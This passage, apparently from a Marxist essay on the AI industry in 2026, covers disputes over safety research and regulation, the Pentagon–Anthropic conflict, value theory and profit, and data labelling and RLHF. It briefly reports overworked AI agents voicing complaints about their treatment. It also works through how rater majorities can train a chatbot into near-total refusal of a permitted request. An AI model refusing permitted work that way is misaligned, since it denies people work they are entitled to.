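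According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, while they said they had put safety ahead of the company's interests. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the only reason he was given for his firing was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he was not given it in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. Balesni understood that the company was accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints OpenAI's full reply, which cites a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say what the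 breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

The institutional argument holds even if the researchers' version is false, because on OpenAI's own account the company owns the records of the incident and decides what its staff may tell an outside investigator. It had already used this power in 2024, when it fired two researchers over alleged leaks, one of them from the team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. A month later it disbanded that team, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. Steinhoff's more specific theory fits this case less well. METR was an outside partner working on a problem OpenAI had given it, but by Korbak's account its report revealed the scale of the incident, which can't have been what the company most wanted from the work.

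The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to explain with Steinhoff's account, in which people who depend on the companies either lose their funding or fit their questions to what the companies can use. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. Wang later put the number of signers at nearly 1,400 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. The signers kept their jobs and asked the state to restrain their employers. But most of their colleagues didn't sign, and the request concerned the pace of development, not who owns the labs.

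### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay, summarised in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get the rules written to suit themselves.

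Sacks's reason is that compliance has fixed costs. If audits cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with revenue of $10 million spends all of it. In a September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he had also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A second Townhall opinion column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), extends this criticism to the whole safety movement, which it says Anthropic's investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz help to fund. Townhall is a conservative site, but a Marxist could make much of the column's argument in different vocabulary.

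Marxists have also made the opposite charge. Sinha's *Progress for Whom?* (2026), published in an Indian communist weekly, argues that companies opposed to regulation have already captured the state, and cites Meta's political fund, which has tens of millions of dollars for fighting state AI laws. If asking for regulation and fighting it both prove that capital is in charge, nothing companies do could count against the thesis, and it isn't worth much. A Marxist could answer that companies compete, so each one supports the rules that hurt its rivals more. That version can be tested by asking who would bear the cost of each proposal.

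| Proposal | Who would probably bear most of the cost | Does it fit the charge of capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risk assessments and outside audits | small developers, relative to their revenue | yes |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese developers and American chip makers | yes |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | labs whose models already do much of this work, including Anthropic | no |
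| Government power to block training or release | whoever has the most powerful model | no |

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports the export controls, and also that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company announced the delay two weeks after its stock market debut, an awkward time to give new shareholders such news. On the other side, the second Townhall column points out that Amodei's September essay never mentioned product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more damage.

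Sacks also explained the caution as good business. He wrote that companies face lawsuits if their models enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He may be right, in which case safety and profit coincide at least some of the time, and the conflict between them is less absolute than Steinhoff claims.

A company's request for regulation is also weak evidence of a trick. In *Capital*, Marx mentions 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, that petitioned for a law in 1863 because competition prevented them from limiting children's working hours by agreement. Marx accepted their explanation. Amodei gives a similar one when he writes that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. If the labs' warnings were meant to win favour in Washington, the effort was going badly by October, when *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported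 that the capital was losing patience with AI leaders. By December the labs had obtained a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on 29 September, but no new federal law. Ochigame had described companies offering voluntary principles to avert legislation, whereas here the companies asked for legislation and the government accepted voluntary commitments.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the American military ruled out two uses of its model Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that this endangered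 a contract worth up to $200 million, as well as Anthropic's business with every military contractor. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks, as Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) confirms. (TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* lists eight, with Oracle.)

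The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a related designation under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged it to refuse on 18 November. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steinhoff says that markets, too, respond to what a company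 does rather than to its reasons.

Sinha reads the affair as proof that the state will exclude anyone who demands even minimal safeguards. The state did use its power as a buyer against a safety rule, and competitors took the business. The military also tried to influence how models behave. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If a large enough customer can get such a tool, what a model refuses depends partly on who is paying for it.

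But Anthropic kept its two limits, even though it was missing out on substantial revenue, as Valinsky (2026) notes in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. Investors didn't desert it either, and its stock market debut in November was the largest in history. A company in a fiercely competitive industry thus kept a principle that cost it money for at least nine months. Perhaps it could do so because the principle was narrow. Contract records that Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* show that both Anthropic and its rivals have close ties to the military, and TechSpot reports that American forces had used Claude in the war with Iran. Several of the companies that replaced Anthropic have also said that their technology won't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

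## Can AI create value? Profit and the investment boom, 2019–2026

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because other customers kept paying and investors expected much more revenue. Marx's theory gives a reason to doubt that AI can meet such expectations for capitalism as a whole. If only living labour adds value, owners who replace people with machines gradually remove the source of their profits. Marxists disagree about whether this still holds when a machine can do most of what a person does, and some doubt that it was ever true.

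### The machine that costs nothing

In the orthodox view, machines only pass on the value they already have, and workers add the rest. According to a book extract from Oxford University Press (2017), owners infer that machines produce value because a better machine does bring its owner extra surplus value.

The philosopher George Caffentzis defended Marx in *Why Machines Cannot Create Value* (1997), using the example of perpetual motion. Hermann von Helmholtz, one of the physicists who ruled out such machines, remarked that their inventors hoped to make money from nothing. Caffentzis replies that the scheme would have failed even if the machines had worked. Suppose someone built a spinning machine that ran for ever, cost nothing and needed nobody to tend it. The first mill owner to get one would grow rich, but once every mill had one, yarn would cost no more than the cotton in it. Caffentzis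 compares the inventor to an alchemist who makes gold cheap by learning to produce it.

The imaginary machine still produces a great deal of yarn. Marx denied only that machines add value, and if value means average social labour, his denial is true by definition. The further claim that value in this sense governs profits needs evidence.

An obvious difficulty is that highly automated firms are often very profitable. Caffentzis explains Marx's answer, which can be illustrated by an economy of two firms with £100 of capital each. One spends £80 on machines and materials and £20 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of £20. The other spends all its capital on machines and employs nobody. If investors move their money to wherever it earns more, both firms end up with the same return of 10%, which is the £20 surplus divided by the total capital of £200. The first firm has to sell a product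 worth £120 for £110, and the second sells a product worth £100 for £110. On this account, the second firm's profit comes from the surplus produced by the first firm's workers. Caffentzis concludes that highly automated industries depend on a mass of cheap labour elsewhere.

A profitable AI company with hardly any employees is therefore consistent with Marx's theory. It isn't evidence for the theory, though, because nobody can observe the transfer, and an economist who thinks machines are productive would also expect both firms to earn 10%. The theory makes a distinctive prediction only about the economy as a whole.

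Caffentzis had some evidence at that level. Experts in the 1960s had promised Americans a life of leisure, but total weekly hours of wage work in the United States rose by 57% between 1970 and 1993, despite robots and computers. This is a fair point against repeated predictions of the end of work, but it is weak evidence about the source of value, because the population grew and many more women took paid jobs.

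He also gives a political reason for Marx's choice of theory. Marx could have argued that machines do create value, and that this value belongs to everyone because science and social labour produced the machines. Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, later argued roughly this. But some of Marx's rivals in the workers' movement were arguing that owners needed workers less and less, and a theory in which all profit comes from workers was a good answer to them.

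### What would make an AI a worker?

If people add value and machines don't, some relevant difference between them must explain it, and being human is not much of an explanation when a program can do the same job.

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright argues that human labour is the ultimate cause of profit because people can invent a product or reorganise a factory, whereas a machine keeps doing its particular job until somebody changes it. In a follow-up letter, *Ian Wright Responds on Machines and Value* (2021), he considers robot taxis that can spot new business opportunities. He argues that people would still create the new surplus value, by reprogramming the robots or replacing them with better ones.

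This makes the theory depend on a guess about what AI will never do. AI now writes much of the code at some software companies, so reprogramming is a risky criterion. Other Marxists object to the argument for different reasons. Gil Schaeffer argued in Cosmonaut that Wright's basic model leaves out new machinery and would apply equally to landlords and peasants. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that Marx never explained value by human creativity, and that he mocked socialists who credited labour with a "supernatural creative power".

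Caffentzis makes a different argument in the second half of his essay. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that a machine can carry out any calculation a person can do by following rules, so mental skill cannot be what distinguishes labour from machines. Caffentzis suggests that the difference is the ability to refuse. A loom can break but cannot refuse to work, while workers can strike, slow down or leave, and an owner has to keep overcoming this resistance.

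In a 2026 experiment, researchers overworked AI agents, and some of the agents voiced Marxist complaints about their treatment. This does not show that the agents suffered or wanted anything, or that AI belongs on the workers' side of this line. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people complain about work, including a good deal of socialist literature, so such a complaint is a likely continuation of a story about a badly treated worker. A strike also gets its force from workers having a life outside the job to go back to, and the agents had none. When a chatbot declines to draft a strike message, it is carrying out its owner's policy, so it is not refusing in Caffentzis's sense.

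*Inhuman Power* (2019), by the media scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, takes the possibility of a machine worker more seriously. According to Khreiche's (2020) *Book Review*, they criticise fellow Marxists who play AI down by pointing to the people hidden behind it, as well as those who expect automation to free everyone from work. The three writers expect AI to become part of the infrastructure of capitalism, as railways did, and ask what would follow if someone built an artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any job.

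Marx defined labour power as the mental and physical abilities of a living human being. Kjøsen, who had raised the question before the book, treats "human" as an assumption Marx never had reason to examine. The economically important feature of labour power is its generality, which lets a weaver learn to drive a cart when a loom can only weave. A general AI would have that flexibility too, but it would lack the other half of Marx's definition of a wage worker, who owns her capacity to work, sells it for a limited time, and has to sell it because she has no other way to live. A company that builds an AI owns it outright, so the AI is constant capital, like a loom. To count as labour power, it would need to own itself and depend on a wage.

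The result is peculiar, because a court could then turn an AI from constant capital into variable capital by granting it legal personhood, even though its work would stay the same. But the result is consistent with Marx's remark that a spinning machine is capital only under certain conditions.

Slavery is the hard case for any rule that something owned cannot create value. Slaveholders bought enslaved people as property, and Marx counted the purchase price as capital tied up like the price of a machine. He also called American plantation owners capitalists, because they sold their cotton on a world market based mostly on free labour. Marx thought that a good's value depends on the labour society normally needs to produce it, so it would be odd if a bale of cotton picked by a hired worker contained new value and an identical bale picked by an enslaved person did not. But if enslaved people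 did create value, being owned does not rule it out, and orthodox Marxists can deny that AI creates value only on the ground that it isn't human.

Counting AI as labour also creates a practical problem. Marx measured value in hours, and an hour of a person's work is a fairly stable unit. But a company can make a program run faster by adding chips, or run a thousand copies at once, so nobody could say how many hours of labour the program had done without first deciding what its work was worth.

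### Steinhoff on the AI industry

The post-operaists argued that workers like those who build these systems need their employers less and less. If they were right, machine learning engineers ought to be the best example. *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (Steinhoff, 2019) tested this using interviews with workers and managers, industry documents and a history of the business.

He followed the work from data preparation through model building to deployment and found that capital still controlled it. Companies were also automating the engineers' own jobs. Google's AutoML automated the search for a suitable model design, which engineers had previously done by trial and error. Steinhoff concluded that the post-operaists had mistaken obsolescence for autonomy, and that if anything was becoming autonomous, it was capital. He developed the argument in a book, *Automation & Autonomy*.

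The first half of this finding is well supported, since people who work in an industry can tell an interviewer who directs their work. The second half is a forecast, and the evidence since then is mixed. AI has taken over much of the routine programming, as Steinhoff expected. But Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, mentions signing bonuses of over $100 million for the most sought-after AI researchers, which companies would not pay if they could do without them.

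Dyer-Witheford does not expect a sudden collapse of employment either. In Justie's interview with him, *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, he describes a "slow tsunami" in which people keep working but gradually lose power over employers who could replace them. He compares it to primitive accumulation in reverse, in which capital discards its workers over some centuries.

Orthodox Marxist theory implies that if capital could operate without human workers, it would produce no surplus value. If it still made a profit, then either AI would have to count as labour, or profit would not depend on labour in the way Marx thought.

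### The falling rate of profit in figures

Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, opens with the same problem. If *c* is constant capital, *v* variable capital and *s* surplus value, the rate of profit is *s* / (*c* + *v*). AI raises *c* relative to *v*. With little or no labour there is little or no surplus value, so the rate of profit approaches zero. Capitalists who expect no profit will not invest.

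In a hypothetical industry, each firm spends £80 on machines and materials and £20 on wages, and an hour of labour adds £1 of value. Each firm's workers put in 40 hours, half of which cover their wages. A new technique then requires more equipment but only 10 hours of labour.

| | Old technique | First firm with the new technique | All firms with the new technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and materials (*c*) | £80 | £95 | £95 |
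| Wages (*v*) | £20 | £5 | £5 |
| Units produced | 120 | 125 | 125 |
| Price per unit | £1.00 | £1.00 | £0.84 |
| Profit | £20 | £25 | £5 |
| Rate of profit | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The first firm's extra profit lasts only until its competitors catch up, as in Marx's example of the new spinning machine. Once they all have the technique, the product is worth only £105, made up of £95 for the machines and materials and £10 for the labour. The price falls to match, leaving every owner worse off even though each acted sensibly.

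Owners could try to recover by cutting wages, but ten hours of labour add only £10, so even if the workers were paid nothing, the rate of profit could not exceed £10 on £95, or about 10.5%. This is the strongest part of Marx's argument, because no increase in exploitation can bring back the original 20%. Marx listed several things that slow the fall, such as longer hours and cheaper machines, and for that reason called it a tendency.

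The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio published a powerful objection in 1961. He proved that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only techniques that lower their costs at current prices, the general rate of profit must rise once prices have settled.

The reason is easiest to see if the product in the table is corn, and the firms also use corn as seed, as payment for equipment and as wages. An outlay of 100 bushels yields 120 under the old technique and 125 under the new one, so the rate of profit rises from 20% to 25%. It stays there when everyone has switched, because a fall in the price of corn lowers costs and revenue in the same proportion. In general, if a bushel takes *a* bushels of corn and *l* hours of labour to produce, and an hour's wage is *w* bushels, then a bushel costs *a* + *wl* bushels and the rate of profit is 1 / (*a* + *wl*) − 1. Owners would not adopt a technique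 that raised this cost, so the techniques they adopt cannot lower the rate of profit. Okishio proved the same for economies with many goods.

The table gives 5% because it counts the seed and equipment at the old price and the harvest at the new one. Ten hours of labour now produce a net 30 bushels, so in the long run a bushel contains only a third of an hour. The workers' wages of 5 bushels then take 1⅔ hours to produce instead of 5, and the workers spend the other 8⅓ hours working for the owner. The rate of surplus value has risen from 100% to 500%. Marx kept it at 100% in his calculation, which is possible in the long run only if real wages triple. In that case the rate of profit does fall, to about 14%.

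Some Marxists accept Okishio's theorem but change one of its assumptions, usually the one about wages. *The Okishio Theorem: An Obituary* rejects this as an unnecessary retreat. It belongs to the temporal single-system interpretation, a school which holds that owners buy inputs at one price and later sell output at another. Freeman's *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* argues that the theorem is false once one takes time into account, and Freeman and Kliman's *Two Concepts of Value, Two Rates of Profit, Two Laws of Motion* (2000) defends this result against critics.

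For the first harvest in the corn example, the temporal calculation gives exactly the 5% in the table. The next year, owners buy their inputs at 84p a bushel and the rate recovers to about 7%. It keeps rising until it reaches Okishio's 25%, unless new inventions push the price down again. The two sides are therefore answering different questions, since Okishio's rate is for an economy that has settled down and the temporal rate is for one that keeps changing.

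The temporal school also needs to know how much money an hour of labour represents, so that it can convert hours into pounds. Mohun and Veneziani (2009), in *The Temporal Single-System Interpretation*, argue that its treatment of this is inconsistent and arbitrary. The dispute is still bitter. When Seth Ackerman used Okishio's theorem in *Jacobin* in 2023, Keller, in *Treating the TSSI of Marx Like a Dead Dog*, accused him of suppressing the temporal reply.

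Okishio's proof seems sound for the question he asked, and it removes the main reason to think that automation by itself must lower the rate of profit. Profit rates can still fall for other reasons. Timcke cites Esteban Maito, who combined data for 14 countries going back to the nineteenth century and found a long decline with partial recoveries. Rising wages, weak demand or too many competing factories could each explain this decline. The temporal school also points to a real danger for individual investors. A company that buys chips today may have to compete in two years with one that bought better chips for less.

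### Is labour the only thing that owners exploit?

The second objection concerns surplus value. In the 1970s the economist Michio Morishima proved that profits are positive if and only if workers are exploited, meaning that they work longer than it takes to produce what they consume. Many Marxists took this as a vindication, but Roemer's objection about corn applies here too. He and others showed that the proof works for any input that every industry needs, directly or indirectly.

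Under the old technique in the corn economy, 100 bushels produce 120, so each bushel takes five sixths of a bushel to make. By the same test, owners exploit corn. They also exploit electricity in any profitable economy that depends on it, because producing a unit of electricity takes less than a unit, even counting the electricity used to feed and house the workers. The mathematics shows that a profitable economy produces more than it uses up, but not that labour is the source of the difference.

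The usual Marxist reply is that corn has no interests, signs no contract and can't be cheated of its time. That is a good reason to care about exploiting workers and not corn, but it gives little reason to think that only workers produce the surplus. It also moves the argument from the arithmetic back to relations between people. A better reply is that firms make corn and chips for profit but do not make workers. If chips are unusually profitable, other firms produce more of them until the advantage disappears. Nobody can manufacture more people when labour is cheap, so the gap between the wage and the product can last. That reply would fail for a general AI, which firms could manufacture, and it implies that people would no longer be special either once AI could take their jobs.

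In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined the extreme case, an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, and concluded that it would still have a rate of profit. In the corn example, 100 bushels would still grow into 125 after the last workers left. The owners could eat the extra corn, store it or trade it with each other. Marx's own ratio would eventually become zero divided by zero, because the machines would no longer contain any labour either. By Marx's definition such a society would not be capitalist, since it would have no wage workers, but its owners would still receive the surplus.

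Whether AI can create value depends mostly on how one defines value. The answer has little bearing on whether AI can make its owners rich, which depends on costs, prices and competition.

### Investment, revenue and losses

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned to spend a total of about half a trillion dollars that year, mostly on data centres and chips. Timcke reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, more than 23 times the figure for China. The cost of training a leading model rose from about $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to perhaps $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and projections for its successors reached $1 billion.

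Timcke sees this as a rising organic composition of capital. Most of the spending goes on chips, buildings and electricity, and only a small part on wages, even at the salaries AI researchers earn. He calls this an inference, because the leading developers had not published audited accounts. He also thinks it endangers their profits, since labour is the source of surplus value. That step does not follow from Marx's theory. In Caffentzis's account, the firm with no workers earned the average profit, so we cannot judge OpenAI's prospects from its small wage bill. Low spending on wages would matter only if it became typical of the whole economy.

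Timcke's commercial argument does not depend on value theory. A developer spends billions before it sells anything, competitors and free models then push prices down, and business customers negotiate discounts. He reports that OpenAI was losing money on its requests in 2025, and that xAI was reportedly losing $1 billion a month. He also writes that answering one more question costs almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the losses. Finding more customers can help a developer recover its costs if each answer is nearly free, but it increases losses if each answer costs more than the customer pays.

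Revenue has grown much faster than he allowed for. The main part of his argument uses figures from 2025, when OpenAI had annual revenue of $12 billion and a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic had revenue of $5 billion and a valuation of $61 billion. In his introduction, he puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $47 billion and its valuation at $965 billion by mid-2026. Its revenue had grown more than ninefold, and its valuation had risen from 12 times revenue to about 21 times.

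In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasters with strong records had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Timcke had also suggested that models were reaching a ceiling, citing the cool reception of GPT-5 in August 2025. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they scored 94% by September.

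The prediction of weak revenue was wrong, but revenue is not profit. Annualised revenue is also a projection, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. If half a trillion dollars' worth of equipment lasts five years, its owners have to earn $100 billion a year just to replace it, before they pay for electricity or staff, and they plan to buy more every year. Comparing this figure with AI revenue is rough, because the three companies use much of the equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But adding up everyone's AI revenue also counts some of the money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay part of what they earn to cloud companies to rent computers.

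A boom can also produce something useful while ruining its investors. British investors lost a great deal of money on railways in the 1840s, but the trains still ran. Similar losses on AI would show that investors paid too much, which also happens in many industries that employ a lot of people.

### Rival explanations of the boom

Marxists who see a problem in the economy behind the boom disagree about what it is. Timcke describes a crisis of accumulation. He argues that returns elsewhere have declined, so investors crowd into the one sector that promises growth and bid up what Marx called fictitious capital, meaning claims on future profits. He also draws on the historian Giovanni Arrighi, who argued that leading powers turn from production to finance as they decline, as the Dutch and the British did. Data centres and power stations fit awkwardly with a turn to finance, as Timcke partly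 recognises, because they are physical investments.

John Bellamy Foster, editor of the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, speaks of monopoly-finance capital. The idea goes back to Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966), in which large firms avoid price wars and so collect more surplus than they can profitably invest. The economy stagnates unless something such as advertising, military spending or financial speculation absorbs the excess. On this theory, AI is the latest outlet for that surplus. Foster's theory differs from Timcke's, in which capitalists have too little profit rather than too much, but both would predict a rush into AI.

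The economist Yanis Varoufakis goes further. In *Technofeudalism* (2023) he argues that the owners of "cloud capital" have replaced markets with private estates, where they collect rent from everyone who wants to trade, and that this is no longer capitalism. The companies that rent computers to AI developers look a little like landlords. But Morozov's objection, that these firms invest and produce as capitalists do, has become stronger since he made it. They now spend half a trillion dollars a year for fear that competitors will outbuild them, whereas feudal lords did not compete through investment in this way.

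Aaron Benanav and Jason Smith have doubted the importance of automation. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Benanav argues that good jobs are scarce because global manufacturing overcapacity has slowed growth, and points out that productivity was rising slowly when an automation boom should have made it rise fast. Smith's *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020) explains why so many people work in services. Machines are bad at much of this work, and workers with few alternatives are often cheaper than the machines that could replace them, as women hauling boats were in Marx's day. Dyer-Witheford accepts Smith's point that people who must sell their labour power will find ever stranger service jobs.

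| Explanation | Why so much money goes into AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis of accumulation (Timcke) | other investments yield too little | AI companies earn steady profits after paying for their equipment |
| Monopoly-finance capital (Foster) | large firms have more surplus than outlets | price wars use up the large firms' surplus |
| Techno-feudalism (Varoufakis) | owners want to collect rent on access | customers switch easily and prices fall to cost |
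| Stagnation (Benanav, Smith) | investors hope to escape slow growth | productivity rises fast across the economy, including services |

Benanav and Smith wrote before chatbots, and language models are aimed at the office and service work that older machines could not do. Benanav and Smith thought cases like the software company that doubled its output in a year were rare. One company is too little evidence to judge whole economies, but if such gains spread, their explanation will be the first to lose support.

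Workers' share of income is another way to test the arithmetic. In the corn economy, wages start at half of net output. If real wages stay fixed while the new technique spreads, as Okishio assumed, the workers' share falls to a sixth and the rate of profit rises. If the rate of surplus value stays fixed instead, as in Marx's calculation, their share remains a half and the rate of profit falls.

Actual labor shares have moved in Okishio's direction, though not nearly as far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of business output at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated the worldwide share at 52.4% in 2024, about 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. A falling share shifts income from workers to profits, so it fits Marx's account of why owners want machines much better than his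 prediction that machines will ruin them. But the American share had been declining since about 2000, long before commercial language models existed, and economists also blame weaker unions, trade and the market power of large firms.

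## The paid human work behind alignment, 2022–2026

Labour's share of income is an average over whole economies, and data workers are a tiny part of those economies. These workers matter to the Marxist argument because their work is part of alignment as companies practise it.

Companies were buying such work long before chatbots. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where firms post small tasks and strangers do them, often for a few cents each. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues used the site to build ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs that about 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped to sort. Machine learning grew rapidly after a neural network won a contest on these photographs by a wide margin in 2012. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist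 Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri predicted that this kind of work would continue as AI improved, because each time engineers automate one task, they attempt a harder one that needs people again.

### A contract in Nairobi

GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had learned from text across the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. To train a filter that would detect such text, OpenAI needed labelled examples. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the work, drawing on hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

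About three dozen people, in three teams, read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one man said he had recurring visions after reading one of the passages. The companies disputed several points.

| | Workers and documents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 (Sama) |
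| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama) |
| Counselling | rare and unhelpful | individual and group sessions, available at any time (Sama) |
| Responsibility for pay and mental health | | Sama's; OpenAI set no productivity targets (OpenAI) |
| Value of the contracts | about $200,000 agreed | about $150,000 in the end (OpenAI) |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. Outsiders don't know how much was left as profit, so the whole difference can't be assumed to be surplus value.

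OpenAI could have afforded its filter without low wages. At the contract rate of $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours of work. Paying the workers another $5 an hour would have added about $60,000, and by January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors. Marx's account, in which wages follow the local cost of living, better explains the low pay, since the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. A mainstream economist would point to the workers' other options and expect a similar figure.

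Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images, including illegal ones, for a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect images of child abuse. Four employees said their managers had instead attributed the cancellation to a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to other tasks without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs. Managers told the workers they no longer wanted to expose staff to such material, and the workers replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

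### From ten ratings to one model

The Kenyan labels trained a filter that works alongside the model, whereas RLHF changes the model itself. The steps below follow Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), with the usual formulas added.

Suppose the warehouse worker's request for a strike message comes up in training. The firm has given its raters written instructions, for example that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model produces answer A, which politely refuses, and answer B, which drafts the message. Ten raters read both, and seven prefer A.

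The firm then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score *r*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. For this pair alone, the best fit is 70%, which requires a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the difference matters, so scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same probability as 5.85 and 5.

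The reward model can now score millions of answers that no rater has seen. In the last step, the firm adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average *r* − β × (distance from the starting model)

Without the second term, the chatbot tends to produce strange answers that score highly only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

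If training works perfectly, it multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(0.85/β). A model that began by giving either answer equally often ends up refusing 70% of the time if β is 1, about 84% if β is 0.5, and 99.98% if β is 0.1. A seven-to-three split among the raters can therefore produce a chatbot that almost always refuses, depending on the β an engineer chooses.

The three raters who preferred B make the score favour A less strongly than it would have if all ten had agreed, but the score does not record their reasons. One may have thought that people have a right to strike whatever the law says, another may have found the refusal preachy, and the third may have clicked the wrong button. The formula treats all three votes as noise around a single scale of quality. Some firms take a majority vote before training, which also removes any record of the minority's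 size. Coyne thinks a majority label can suit a question of fact, or a firm that only wants to reproduce its own opinion. It does not suit an attempt to learn what a community thinks, because the disagreement is then part of what the firm is trying to measure.

Any procedure that ends in one decision overrules whoever disagrees with it. In a parliament, 70% of the votes can decide the whole of a law, although the losing side can state its case and try again later. Firms can also ask raters for more than a preference. Google's DeepMind has asked them whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against giving financial advice, which at least records what the objection was.

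### Whose judgement the ratings carry

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what people find offensive. Or they may have authority of their own, like a small legislature that represents the public and binds the company. Coyne finds all three in published research, often in combinations that don't make sense.

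OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, another forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear case of extension. In their 2022 paper, the researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences". They used a shared chat room to answer raters' questions about difficult cases, and they tended to turn down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The researchers planned the work and the raters carried it out, which is close to Taylor's system as Braverman described it.

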